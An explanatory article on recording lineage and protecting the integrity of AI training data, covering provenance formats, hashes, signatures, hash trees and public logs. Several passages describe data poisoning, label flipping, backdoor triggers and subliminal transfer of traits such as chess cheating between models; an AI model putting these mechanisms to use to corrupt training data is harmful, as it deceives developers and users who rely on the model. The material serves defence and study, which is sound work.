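# Traceability, integrity and confidentiality requirements for the data and feedback that train AI systems

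## How data and feedback change an AI system

Traceability, integrity and confidentiality requirements specify what a developer must record about each piece of data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, how the developer must check it, and who may see it. These requirements matter because training rarely ends when a product goes on sale. Developers collect new documents, buy labels, gather users' ratings and generate text with other models to change systems that people already rely on. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), the European standards body ETSI considered what a standard for such data might contain and found no existing framework written for the purpose.

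### Training and retraining

A language model consists of some code and a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the gap almost at random. The training software then changes the parameters very slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable, and repeats this step over millions of sentences. Each document therefore slightly changes many parameters, and its changes are mixed with those from every other document, so the model contains no separate entry for it that anyone could look up later.

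Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) that the previous stage produced. Few companies publish the whole sequence, but the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes it. The team first trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage, pretraining, gives a model most of its knowledge. A middle stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In post-training, the team trained five separate copies of the model on tasks such as search and tool use, with an automatic score for each attempt. It then merged the copies into one and fine-tuned the result, which means it continued training the model on a smaller, selected set of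 data. This set consisted of demonstrations of good work and came to about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the amount used in the first two stages.

Data used late in training can affect a model far more than its volume suggests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a small model from the Allen Institute for AI whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the institute redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. A standard that scaled its checks to the size of each dataset could easily give too little scrutiny to small datasets that have a large effect.

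Retraining is any training that changes the parameters of a system already in use. It includes fine-tuning and learning from feedback. ETSI drew the process as a loop in which an operator deploys a model, monitors it, adds its observations to the data and trains the model again. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, writes that most other providers release a new model every few months. In March 2026 Cursor said it could produce a new checkpoint of a coding agent every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, a data science publication, in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards based on, for example, whether the user kept the edit or sent an annoyed follow-up, updates the parameters, runs a set of tests and deploys the result. No staff could read that much material in five hours, so any check that covers all the data has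 to run automatically.

### From preferences to a reward model

Predicting text does not by itself produce useful answers. Lambert describes a strong model, fresh from pretraining, that was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then continued with a jumble of unrelated web text. The classic remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on questions and answers. Second, they show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and use this preference data to train another model, the reward model, to score any answer. Third, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the main model's parameters to favor the kinds of answer that scored well. A few thousand comparisons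 can therefore shape the model's replies to questions that no rater saw.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, links the choices to the scores. If two answers i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a person prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) across all the comparisons, where σ is the logistic function and r is a response's score.

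The push that one comparison exerts on the gap between two scores equals the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice. If the reward model gives the better answer an 88% probability and the rater agrees, the push is 0.12. If someone reverses that label, the push is 0.88 in the wrong direction, about seven times as strong. A false label therefore moves the reward model more than a true one does wherever the model already favors the better answer, although enough correct comparisons of similar answers will outweigh one reversed label.

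Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in preference data is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some developers train directly on these pairs of answers, without a reward model. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, many now use a program to verify the outcome, which adds another input that someone can get wrong or tamper with.

### Feedback that leaves the parameters alone

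Much of what looks like teaching doesn't change a model's parameters. A customer who types "no, the other order" gets a different reply because the model now reads that sentence along with the rest of the conversation. Some assistants store notes about a user and read them again in later conversations. Operators similarly use standing instructions to supply information in every user's conversations. For example, Simon Willison quotes a notice in the instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model about export controls that postdate its training data. The model has this information only while the notice remains in its instructions.

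Deleting stored text undoes the changes it caused, but changes to a model's parameters are harder to undo. When a user withdraws permission to train on their chats, Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* to leave those chats out of future training runs, but the data remains in models it has already trained. Requirements on training data concern only feedback that changes the parameters.

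Users often cannot tell which kind of feedback they are giving. A thumbs-down in ChatGPT looks like a comment on one answer, but OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may use the entire conversation for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general.

### Who supplies the inputs

Six kinds of input can alter a deployed system, and they differ in who holds the pen.

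| Input | Who controls the content | When it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collected documents | Whoever publishes or edits the page | Pretraining, and each later refresh |
| Purchased data | The seller, and the seller's own suppliers | Any stage, on delivery |
| Raters' labels and examples | Paid workers, often through a contractor | Fine-tuning and reward-model training |
| User feedback | Anyone with access to the product | After release |
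| Operators' corrections | Staff of the organisation that runs the system | After release |
| Model-generated data | Whoever runs and prompts the generating model | Any stage |

A single commercial model can draw on almost all of these. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, pages that the company's crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026, users' chats and feedback, employees' use of internal models, synthetic data and physical texts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models also describes paid raters, whom the company reaches through data work platforms. They select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

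User ratings are easy to collect, but they reveal very little about why a user was unhappy. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), engineers working on an internal assistant at the chip maker NVIDIA examined 1,224 ratings, 729 positive and 495 negative. They traced 26 of the negative ratings to questions that the system had sent to the wrong component, and estimated that about 16 more came from badly rephrased questions. They put the remaining 91.5% of the negative ratings in a category called "other".

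Corrections from staff contain more information. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 40 customer-support employees at Airbnb work with an assistant that offered two draft replies to each message. The employees marked the better draft, stated whether they had used it and why, scored the help articles behind it and flagged any that were missing. They covered more than 5,000 cases, and the company went from updates that took three months to weekly ones. An automatic filter still removed 34.5% of the examples before they reached the model that writes the replies. Zhao and colleagues also found that retraining on a mixture of old and new annotations worked better than retraining on new ones alone. It therefore makes sense to reuse records across several rounds of training, but this means a bad record can affect the model more than once.

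Model-generated data is now a major part of training data. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loop in which an agent that operates computer screens produces new attempts at its tasks. Its developers add the good attempts to the fine-tuning set, move the weaker ones to an earlier and broader training stage, and train the next version on both. The next version can therefore learn errors that the sorting missed, even when no outsider is involved.

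In a hypothetical example, a retailer retrains its customer-service assistant every month on 1,000,000 records. Of these, 900,000 are documents, 60,000 are examples that raters wrote, 30,000 are user ratings and 10,000 are corrections by the retailer's own support staff, whom it counts as operators. The user ratings make up 3% of the records, but if the retailer uses them to train a reward model, that model's scores affect what the assistant learns from every practice answer.

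### What the three properties mean

ETSI defines confidentiality as assurance that only authorised people can access the information. The retailer's ratings are attached to conversations that contain names and addresses, and its corrections reveal internal policy.

ETSI defined integrity in 2021, and again in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), as "assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods". But the standard tool that ETSI described for protecting integrity is a signed hash, a short value computed from the data that changes if the data changes. A hash can show only that the data hasn't changed since it was signed, not that it was accurate in the first place. The 2025 document also refers to the "integrity, or quality" of a dataset, as though the words were interchangeable.

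An integrity check shows whether a record has changed since it was recorded. Finding out whether the record was sound when it arrived takes a content check, which hashing cannot replace. Suppose a support employee at the retailer "corrects" the refund period from 30 days to 14, although the policy still allows 30. If the retailer hashes the correction on arrival, every later integrity check will confirm that it is intact, but the assistant will still learn the wrong period. Now suppose the employee enters the right figure and a contractor with database access alters it a week later. A content check on arrival would have found nothing wrong, and only a comparison of hashes exposes the change.

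Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves, and it can exploit either gap. ETSI distinguishes injecting new items, changing labels and modifying existing data. An attacker who posts false ratings injects new items, and the retailer's database will store them exactly as sent. Rewriting stored documents requires access to the store, and integrity checks can detect the alteration. A dishonest rater can enter a false label at the start, or an intruder can change a true one later. The attacker may want to damage the model generally or to do something narrower, such as plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers chosen behaviour when it appears in a request. ETSI notes that poor collection can also degrade a dataset by accident.

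One case in the 2021 report shows that an attacker may need very little access. A chatbot for people aged 18 to 24 was trained on its social media conversations. Within 24 hours, a coordinated group of users had made the bot's messages increasingly offensive without needing to break into a database, and the bot was soon offline. An integrity check would have passed every stored message if it matched what the user had typed.

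Traceability is the ability to trace an item forward to the models it trained, and a model back to the items that trained it. ETSI did not define the term, but the abstract in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, AI Standards Hub's catalogue entry for the 2021 report, lists traceability among the aims. If the retailer discovers that a help page was wrong in March, forward tracing identifies the monthly releases that used it. If the assistant starts to promise refunds that the retailer does not offer, backward tracing identifies the records that went into that release. It does not show which records caused the error, since all 1,000,000 may have affected the same parameters. Tracing in either direction works only if someone logged, at the time, which records entered which training run.

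## Lineage records: what to write down about each item

Before an item enters a training run, several programs may have copied, cleaned and filtered it, and each could have introduced an error. Writers on data management disagree about what to call an account of this history. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for an item's origin and "lineage" for its later changes, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes lineage one part of provenance, which also includes ownership and legal rights. Whichever terms are used, a developer who has to trace a bad item needs a record of its origin, its changes and the training runs that used it.

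### Lineage as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, completed PROV, a general model for lineage records, in 2013. PROV represents history as a graph whose nodes are entities, activities and agents. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, defines an entity as "a physical, digital, or conceptual thing with fixed aspects", such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity. Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, an activity "used" one entity, and a second entity "was generated by" the activity and "was derived from" the first.

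For web data, the fixed entity is the copy that a crawler fetched at a particular moment. A web address is a poor entity because the page behind it changes, a problem W3C (2012) illustrated with the data behind a daily weather report.

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example collects a parcel carrier's page about lost deliveries. The graph for that page has five activities.

| Activity | What it used | What it generated | Agent |
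|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The page as the site served it at 09:14 on 3 March | Raw copy | Crawler, run by the data team |
| Cleaning | Raw copy | Text without menus and adverts | Cleaning script, version 12 |
| Deduplication | That text and two near-identical ones from other sites | One kept text | Deduplication program |
| Mixing | The kept text and 999,999 other records | March training set | Engineer who set the proportions |
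| Training | March training set and February's model | March model | Training team |

Backward tracing starts at the March model and follows the links up the table to the carrier's site. Forward tracing follows the same links down, so the retailer only has to record them once. A list of each month's records isn't enough, as the last row also shows. If the retailer starts each month's training from the previous month's parameters, the April model descends from the carrier's page even if the April training set leaves that page out.

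The record needs a separate entry for how the sources were mixed. Developers often repeat some sources and sample only part of others, so a page can be in the dataset but never be used in training. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that the record of a training run should include the datasets' versions and hashes, the sampling policy, the code, the software environment, the random seeds, the start and end times, and hashes of the output files. With the code and the seed, an engineer can usually work out which records were sampled.

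Nobody could write these links by hand for a million records. OpenLineage, an open format for lineage events, lets data-processing programs report their inputs and outputs as they run. Versioning tools also record some of the links. DVC, for example, stores a dataset separately from the training code but keeps a small text file with the dataset's hash alongside the code, so each saved version of the code points to the exact data that went with it. Comparing March's version with April's shows which rows disappeared, but the engineer still needs a record of the activity in between to find out why.

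### Fields for each kind of item

For public data, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time of collection. Developers usually learn of a poisoning attack after training, if at all, and then have to find out whether they collected the page while it was poisoned. If someone vandalised the carrier's page from 2 to 4 March, the retailer's copy from 3 March is suspect, but a copy from 10 March probably isn't.

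The address and time are enough only if somebody knows when the attack began and ended, and if the site served every visitor the same text. A hash of the raw copy lets the retailer compare what it received with a known bad version. For commercial datasets, ETSI suggests adding the supplier's contact details and a link to the documentation. The fields below add what a developer would need to know after an incident.

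| Field | Web page | Purchased dataset | Model-generated item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Full address | Seller and the seller's own sources | Exact version of the generating model, and its base model |
| Time | When the crawler fetched it | Delivery date and period covered | When the model wrote it |
| Method | Crawler version | How the seller collected and labelled it | Full prompt, standing instructions and sampling settings |
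| Content | Hash of the raw copy | Hash of each delivered file | Hash of the output before filtering |
| Permission | Licence and the site's crawling rules that day | Licence, permitted uses and expiry date | Terms of use of the generating model |
| Changes | Cleaning and deduplication steps | Same, plus the seller's known steps | Filters, and any model that scored or selected the item |
| Use | Training runs | Training runs | Training runs, and whether they used text or probabilities |

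Ratings and paid labels also need an identifier for the person who gave them.

### Why the generating model belongs in the record

The last column is useful because a developer can miss something important when judging model-generated data only by reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pick up another's traits from text that has no apparent connection with those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

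Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the student about its favourite animal. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard instructions in place, it did so in up to 50.4%.

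A content check on those lists would have found only numbers. The teacher was an ordinary model, and its preference for wolves came entirely from an instruction. A record of the teacher's name and version without its instructions would have left out the cause.

In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so that both started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Under certain conditions, when a student starts from the teacher's initial parameters, training it to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its parameters toward the teacher's. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer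 also failed between Qwen and OLMo, an open model. Qwen students trained on numbers from a tiger-loving OLMo teacher chose tigers 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% before training.

Later work weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small open models and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

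| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A different base model therefore makes transfer weaker and rarer, but doesn't rule it out. A developer could use the base-model field to decide which generated data to examine first, though not to exempt the rest from examination.

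The effect is real but fragile. It is still unclear how often it occurs in commercial training, and nobody has yet shown how large it is in a leading company's training. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it trains only a small added set. It also mostly vanished when they removed Qwen's standard instructions from the test, with the 50.4% for wolves falling to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the parameters, but in a model with only 160 million of them.

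Dubiński and colleagues found that traits more serious than harmless animal preferences can also pass through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, they altered a teacher's internal activity so that the teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

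In both of those tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. The record should therefore state whether a training run used these probabilities or just the text. But plain text was enough for a simpler skill. A student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.

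A model can also influence training data by selecting examples it didn't write. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a test that used a small model's scores to select, from 740,000 existing preference pairs, 25,000 that fitted a chosen trait, such as sycophancy, without changing any text or labels. Every student trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than students trained on a random selection, even when the student was a different model from the scorer. If the retailer uses a model to choose its "best" support conversations, it should record that model too.

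Researchers are developing ways to detect such signals. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), some methods can pick out the affected part of a dataset. Another method stops a trait from appearing in a model's answers when only a minority of the datasets for a task carry it, but the model can still learn the trait. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found similar transfer in models that handle images, warns against relying only on the content of generated data. Lineage records don't detect these signals, but a developer who learns that a generating model was faulty can use them to find everything it wrote or selected, however innocent the text looks.

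### One record per dataset, batch or item

Lineage records can describe a whole dataset, a batch that arrived together (such as one night's crawl of one website) or a single item. *Tracing the Data Trail* also lists document chunks, sentences and tokens as possible levels. ETSI's minimum for a scraped page implies one record per page, because the address and time differ between pages.

For the retailer, we assume that a record takes 1 kilobyte, enough for a web address, a few dates, two hashes and some identifiers, and that the average batch holds 1,000 items.

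| Level | Records per month | Storage per month | What the retailer must recheck if one page is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 4 | 4 kilobytes | All 900,000 documents |
| Batch | 1,000 | 1 megabyte | About 1,000 documents |
| Item | 1,000,000 | 1 gigabyte | One document |

A list of the items used in each training run adds about 8 megabytes a month, at 8 bytes per item. If 90% of the item records carry over from the previous month, the retailer needs 100,000 new ones, or 100 megabytes. Even rewriting every record each month would produce only 12 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

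ETSI (2024) warned that detailed metadata could produce a massive storage overhead. K2-Horizon's first pretraining stage used 15.1 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document and one kilobyte per record, that would be about 15 billion documents and 15 terabytes of records. The text itself would take up about 60 terabytes at roughly 4 bytes per token, so the records would add about a quarter to the storage. If each token had its own record, the records would take up hundreds of times more space than the text.

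The storage required is therefore a weak reason not to keep item records. It is harder to make every program in the chain, including old scripts and tools from outside suppliers, preserve the identifiers. There is little evidence on how much work this takes. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and traceability methods and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

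### What the main formats can express

Sellers, developers and auditors can exchange lineage records more easily if they use the same format. Of the main candidates, Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers data in the most detail. According to MLCommons (2026), version 1.0 gave datasets a standard machine-readable description, and version 1.1 added lineage that software can process. The ODI, a British institute for open data, says the new adopters include Common Crawl, which publishes a large archive of web pages.

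MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, published on 29 January 2026, recommends PROV's vocabulary and lets developers attach it to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One of its examples links every image label to the person who made it, and another attributes a column of labels to a particular version of a data-generating program.

These features are optional. Croissant requires such properties as a name, a licence, a creator and a publication date, but not the sources from which the creator derived the data. A file can therefore conform to version 1.1 and contain almost no lineage. Croissant describes only datasets, so a developer needs another record to connect a dataset with the training runs that used it.

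The MLCommons specification's rules for "live" datasets, which keep growing, can make it hard to tell which user feedback a model was trained on. MLCommons advises against giving a hash for any file that is still changing, and against raising the version number just because new data has arrived. If a retailer keeps its user ratings in one growing file, "version 1.0" could mean March's ratings or April's, and there is no hash to tell them apart. The specification also describes a better arrangement, in which the owner writes a separate file each day and never changes it again. Each daily file can then have its own hash, and the record of a training run can list the files it used.

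SPDX and CycloneDX come from software security, where a bill of materials lists the components inside a program. SPDX 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for how the data was collected and prepared and a link between a model and a dataset it was trained on. For CycloneDX, ETSI suggests that developers of open models publish a signed machine-learning bill of materials with the model's dependencies and their versions and licences.

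Both formats work well for a model made from a few dozen named parts. The retailer could list "carrier help pages, March" as one component, but a bill of materials with a million components would be of little use. Tan and colleagues therefore put a model's identity, security scans and required permissions in a CycloneDX 1.6 file, and the data lineage in separate signed statements about the training run. They also observe that security frameworks designed for software largely overlook data lineage.

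The Data Provenance Standards cover data that passes between organisations. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, wrote version 1.0.0, and a committee at the standards body OASIS is turning it into a formal specification. *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (OASIS, 2026) describes a common set of metadata for data's origin, movement, integrity, quality and intended use. The first draft is dated 7 May 2026 and was open for comment until 12 June. A shared format would be most useful for purchased data, because a buyer could demand the same fields from every seller. The buyer would still have to keep its own record of what it did with the data.

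### Where the chain breaks

The simplest way to lose lineage is to merge two files without first adding a column for the source, because nobody can reliably separate the rows afterward. Public post-training datasets often build on earlier ones, and *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reports that information about their origins is scattered across papers, project pages and blogs, rarely in a standard form. *Tracing the Roots* used a group of AI agents to read these documents and rebuild the lineage graph, working back until they reached datasets with no identifiable source. *OpenDataArena* (2025) adds human checks to a similar process. Both projects recover links between whole datasets, so a developer can't use either to find out where a particular row came from.

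Deduplication breaks lineage in a less obvious way. Suppose the retailer's program finds the carrier's text on three sites and keeps the copy from a discussion forum. When the carrier later announces that someone tampered with its page, the retailer searches its records for the carrier's address and finds nothing, although the tampered text is in the training set. To prevent this, the record of the kept copy should also list the sources of the dropped copies. At 150 bytes per source and two dropped copies for each of the 900,000 documents, this would add about 270 megabytes.

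*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that choosing among almost identical images can transfer a preference to the model trained on them. The record should therefore include the rule for choosing which near-duplicate to keep.

File names are poor identifiers because people rename files and reuse old names for new contents. A link by name then leads nowhere or, worse, to the wrong data. A hash of the contents avoids both problems. Model names are also vague. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) notes that many records of open models refer to a family name instead of giving machine-readable provenance. If the record of a model-generated item listed only "Qwen", the retailer could not tell whether the generator shared a base with its own assistant.

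Finally, a record can be complete but wrong. PROV specifies how to represent lineage but not how to keep it trustworthy, and ETSI gives the example of someone altering a dataset's stated creator or the log of its processing. A signature can reveal later tampering, but it doesn't show that the entry was accurate when signed. Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed if nobody checks the record. The first example in the Croissant specification has two SHA-256 fields with 32-character values, although a SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long in the usual notation. The values may only be placeholders, but a program that checked real files against them would reject every file.

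Software can catch errors like that by recomputing the hash. A false source or a missing step takes more work to find. The retailer could draw a few hundred records at random each month, run the recorded programs on the stored raw copies, and check whether the output matches the text used in training.

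## Hashes, signatures and logs: detecting later changes

A stored hash would reveal the contractor's change to the retailer's refund period, unless the contractor could replace the hash too. Signing the hash makes it much harder to replace, and recording it in a public log makes it hard for even the retailer to replace.

### Hashes

The usual choice is SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that the data is unchanged.

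MD5, an older hash function, no longer protects against deliberate file substitution. An attacker can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, get the harmless one approved and swap in the other later. MD5 remains common in medical imaging because it is faster, according to *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025). It can detect disk faults, which may corrupt files unnoticed over the years, but a developer worried about poisoning should use SHA-256. To detect a change, someone must recompute a file's hash and compare it with the stored one. The same paper recommends hashing each file on arrival and repeating the check regularly.

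For downloaded data, the check also depends on what the publisher provides. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) collected 37 public releases of battery measurements and hashed all 7,209 files. Publishers had supplied hashes for 5,935 of them, and all of these matched. The other 1,274 files had no publisher hash, so the paper recorded its own. Those hashes let later users confirm that they have the same files, but not that these are the files the publisher meant to release. Even a publisher's hash offers little protection if it is on the same website as the file, because an intruder who controls the site can replace both.

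### Signatures

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The retailer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who may need to check its data. To sign a dataset, the retailer computes the dataset's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to make a new one.

ETSI describes a check in which the verifier first tests the signature against the stated hash, then hashes the data again and compares the new hash with the stated one. The second step fails if the contractor changes only the refund period, and the first fails if the contractor also replaces the hash.

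The person checking still has to know that the public key belongs to the retailer. Two companies that work together can confirm this directly. For larger groups, ETSI suggests a public key infrastructure, in which a trusted third party confirms who owns each key.

### A hash tree with four records

With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the retailer doesn't have to sign each of its million records separately, which would mean making and storing a million signatures. A hash tree also lets someone check a single record without having all the others, which they would need if the retailer hashed the whole dataset as one long file.

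Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses two-digit hashes and two made-up rules. The first rule hashes a record by multiplying its number by 37, adding 11 if its label is "good", and keeping the last two digits. The second combines two hashes by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The last column shows what happens if someone flips the label of record 3.

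| Step | Original labels | Record 3 flipped to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 (good) | 48 | 48 |
| Record 2 (bad) | 74 | 74 |
| Record 3 (good) | 22 | 11 |
| Record 4 (good) | 59 | 59 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 62 | 62 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 79 | 46 |
| Root | 39 | 08 |

The retailer signs only the root, 39. Flipping one label changes that record's hash, the hash above it and the root. Anyone who kept the original tree can find the altered record by following the differences down from the root, but restoring the old label requires a backup.

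An auditor who trusts the signed root can check record 3 without seeing the other records. The retailer sends the record and two hashes, 59 and 62. The auditor hashes the record to get 22, combines 22 with 59 to get 79, then combines 62 with 79 to get 39. A cheat could easily find other numbers that also lead to 39 under these toy rules, but nobody knows how to do the same with SHA-256.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for n records takes log₂ n hashes, rounded up. Checking one record among 1,000,000 takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes, while the complete tree takes about 64 megabytes. When the retailer makes a legitimate correction, it recomputes only the 20 hashes above that record and signs the new root. Quipu-Log, a logging tool, relies on the same arithmetic to let an outside auditor check one entry without receiving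 terabytes of logs.

### Public logs

A signature doesn't stop the signer from signing another version. The retailer could alter its March training set in June, sign the new root, and claim that the altered set was the original. It could also show different signed versions to different auditors.

A public append-only log makes this much harder. On 31 March, the retailer sends its signed root to the log. The log's operator adds it as a new entry, builds a hash tree over all the entries so far and regularly publishes a signed root for the whole log. The training data stays private, although publishing hashes of short, guessable records could reveal their contents.

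The operator might also cheat. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) assumes the operator could gain by leaving an entry out, or by adding one today and removing it tomorrow. Two kinds of proof guard against this. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and works like the auditor's check of record 3. A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date.

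The toy rules show how a consistency proof works. Suppose the log has four entries and a root of 39, and the operator adds four more with a combined hash of 64. The new root is 3 × 39 + 7 × 64 = 565, which shortens to 65. Anyone who saved the 39 needs only the 64 to confirm that the first four entries are still there and unchanged. If the operator had rewritten one of them, the old half of the tree would no longer give 39. In a real log, the size of this proof also grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

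Such logs became established through Certificate Transparency, a system that records the certificates browsers use to identify websites. Google's *Transparent Logging* extends the method to any kind of data. In an early draft of the certificate system, Laurie explains that someone who holds the log's signed timestamp for an entry can demand an inclusion proof, and that failure to supply one is evidence of misconduct. People outside the company also have to save old roots and compare them, because otherwise the operator can keep two logs and show each to a different audience.

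The three measures build on one another.

| What the retailer uses | Whom it catches | Who can still get away with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hash stored with the data | Someone who alters only the data | Someone who can also replace the hash |
| Signed hash | Someone without the private key | Someone who has the key and signs again |
| Signed hash in a public log | Someone who signs a new version and backdates it | Someone who altered the data before the first entry |

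In May 2025, US security agencies and international partners jointly published CISA's *AI Data Security* guidance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to data. A ledger that only its owner holds is much weaker than a public log, because the owner can rewrite and re-sign all of it.

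### Signing every hand-over

Protecting the finished training set isn't enough, because someone could already have tampered with an earlier step or might interfere with a later one. To cover the complete chain, ETSI's 2021 report would protect at least the following:

- the raw data
- exact information about the preprocessing
- the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings
- the random seeds
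- the initial and final parameter values, with intermediate ones optional
- the output of training and testing

The random seeds determine the order in which training uses the data. ETSI mentions research in which attackers made a model worse just by reordering its training data. In such an attack, every record would still pass its own integrity check. The test output belongs on the list because someone who can edit it can get a bad model approved.

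Checking the whole chain essentially means repeating the training, which takes a great deal of computation. ETSI suggests that checking some intermediate steps may be enough, but warns that a strong attacker would probably defeat this partial check. Proving facts about the training run with less computation is a separate problem. Checking all of the data takes little computation.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, describes a pipeline in which each stage signs its output and the next stage verifies the signature before using it. The example is a system that identifies vehicles by sound. Its stages run from audio recordings and their labels, through spectrograms (pictures of the sound) and the division into training and test sets, to the finished model. After producing the spectrograms, the pipeline builds a hash tree with one entry per clip:

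entry = SHA-256(clip number, label, hash of the recording, hash of the spectrogram)

Each entry includes the label, so changing a label changes the root even if the audio stays the same. The training program recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs from the signed root.

Dahme shows that changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car" made a model mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The dataset has about 9,600 clips from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Overall accuracy was a poor test, since a program that always answered "car" would score about 84%. The 48 labels were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the result doesn't mean that 48 would be enough in a dataset with thousands of trucks.

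Spot checks would be unreliable here, because an auditor who compared 100 randomly chosen labels with the originals would miss all 48 changes about 60% of the time. Recomputing the root would detect even a single changed label.

Signed hand-overs don't detect changes made before signing, a weakness that Dahme doesn't address. The paper's attackers include a compromised labelling company, but if that company flips the labels before it signs them, every later check will succeed. Similarly, an altered preprocessing script can turn good recordings into bad spectrograms, which the pipeline will then sign. This is a good reason to hash the script as well as its output.

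Dahme also worries about how long signatures will last. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that most systems use today, and a developer may need to prove ten years later where its training data came from. The pipeline therefore uses ML-DSA-65, a signature method approved by the US standards institute NIST in 2024 that should withstand such computers. SHA-256 doesn't need replacing. A public log would also help, since a forger in 2036 could imitate a signature from 2026 but couldn't insert it into log roots that other people had saved in 2026.

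### What checking costs at scale

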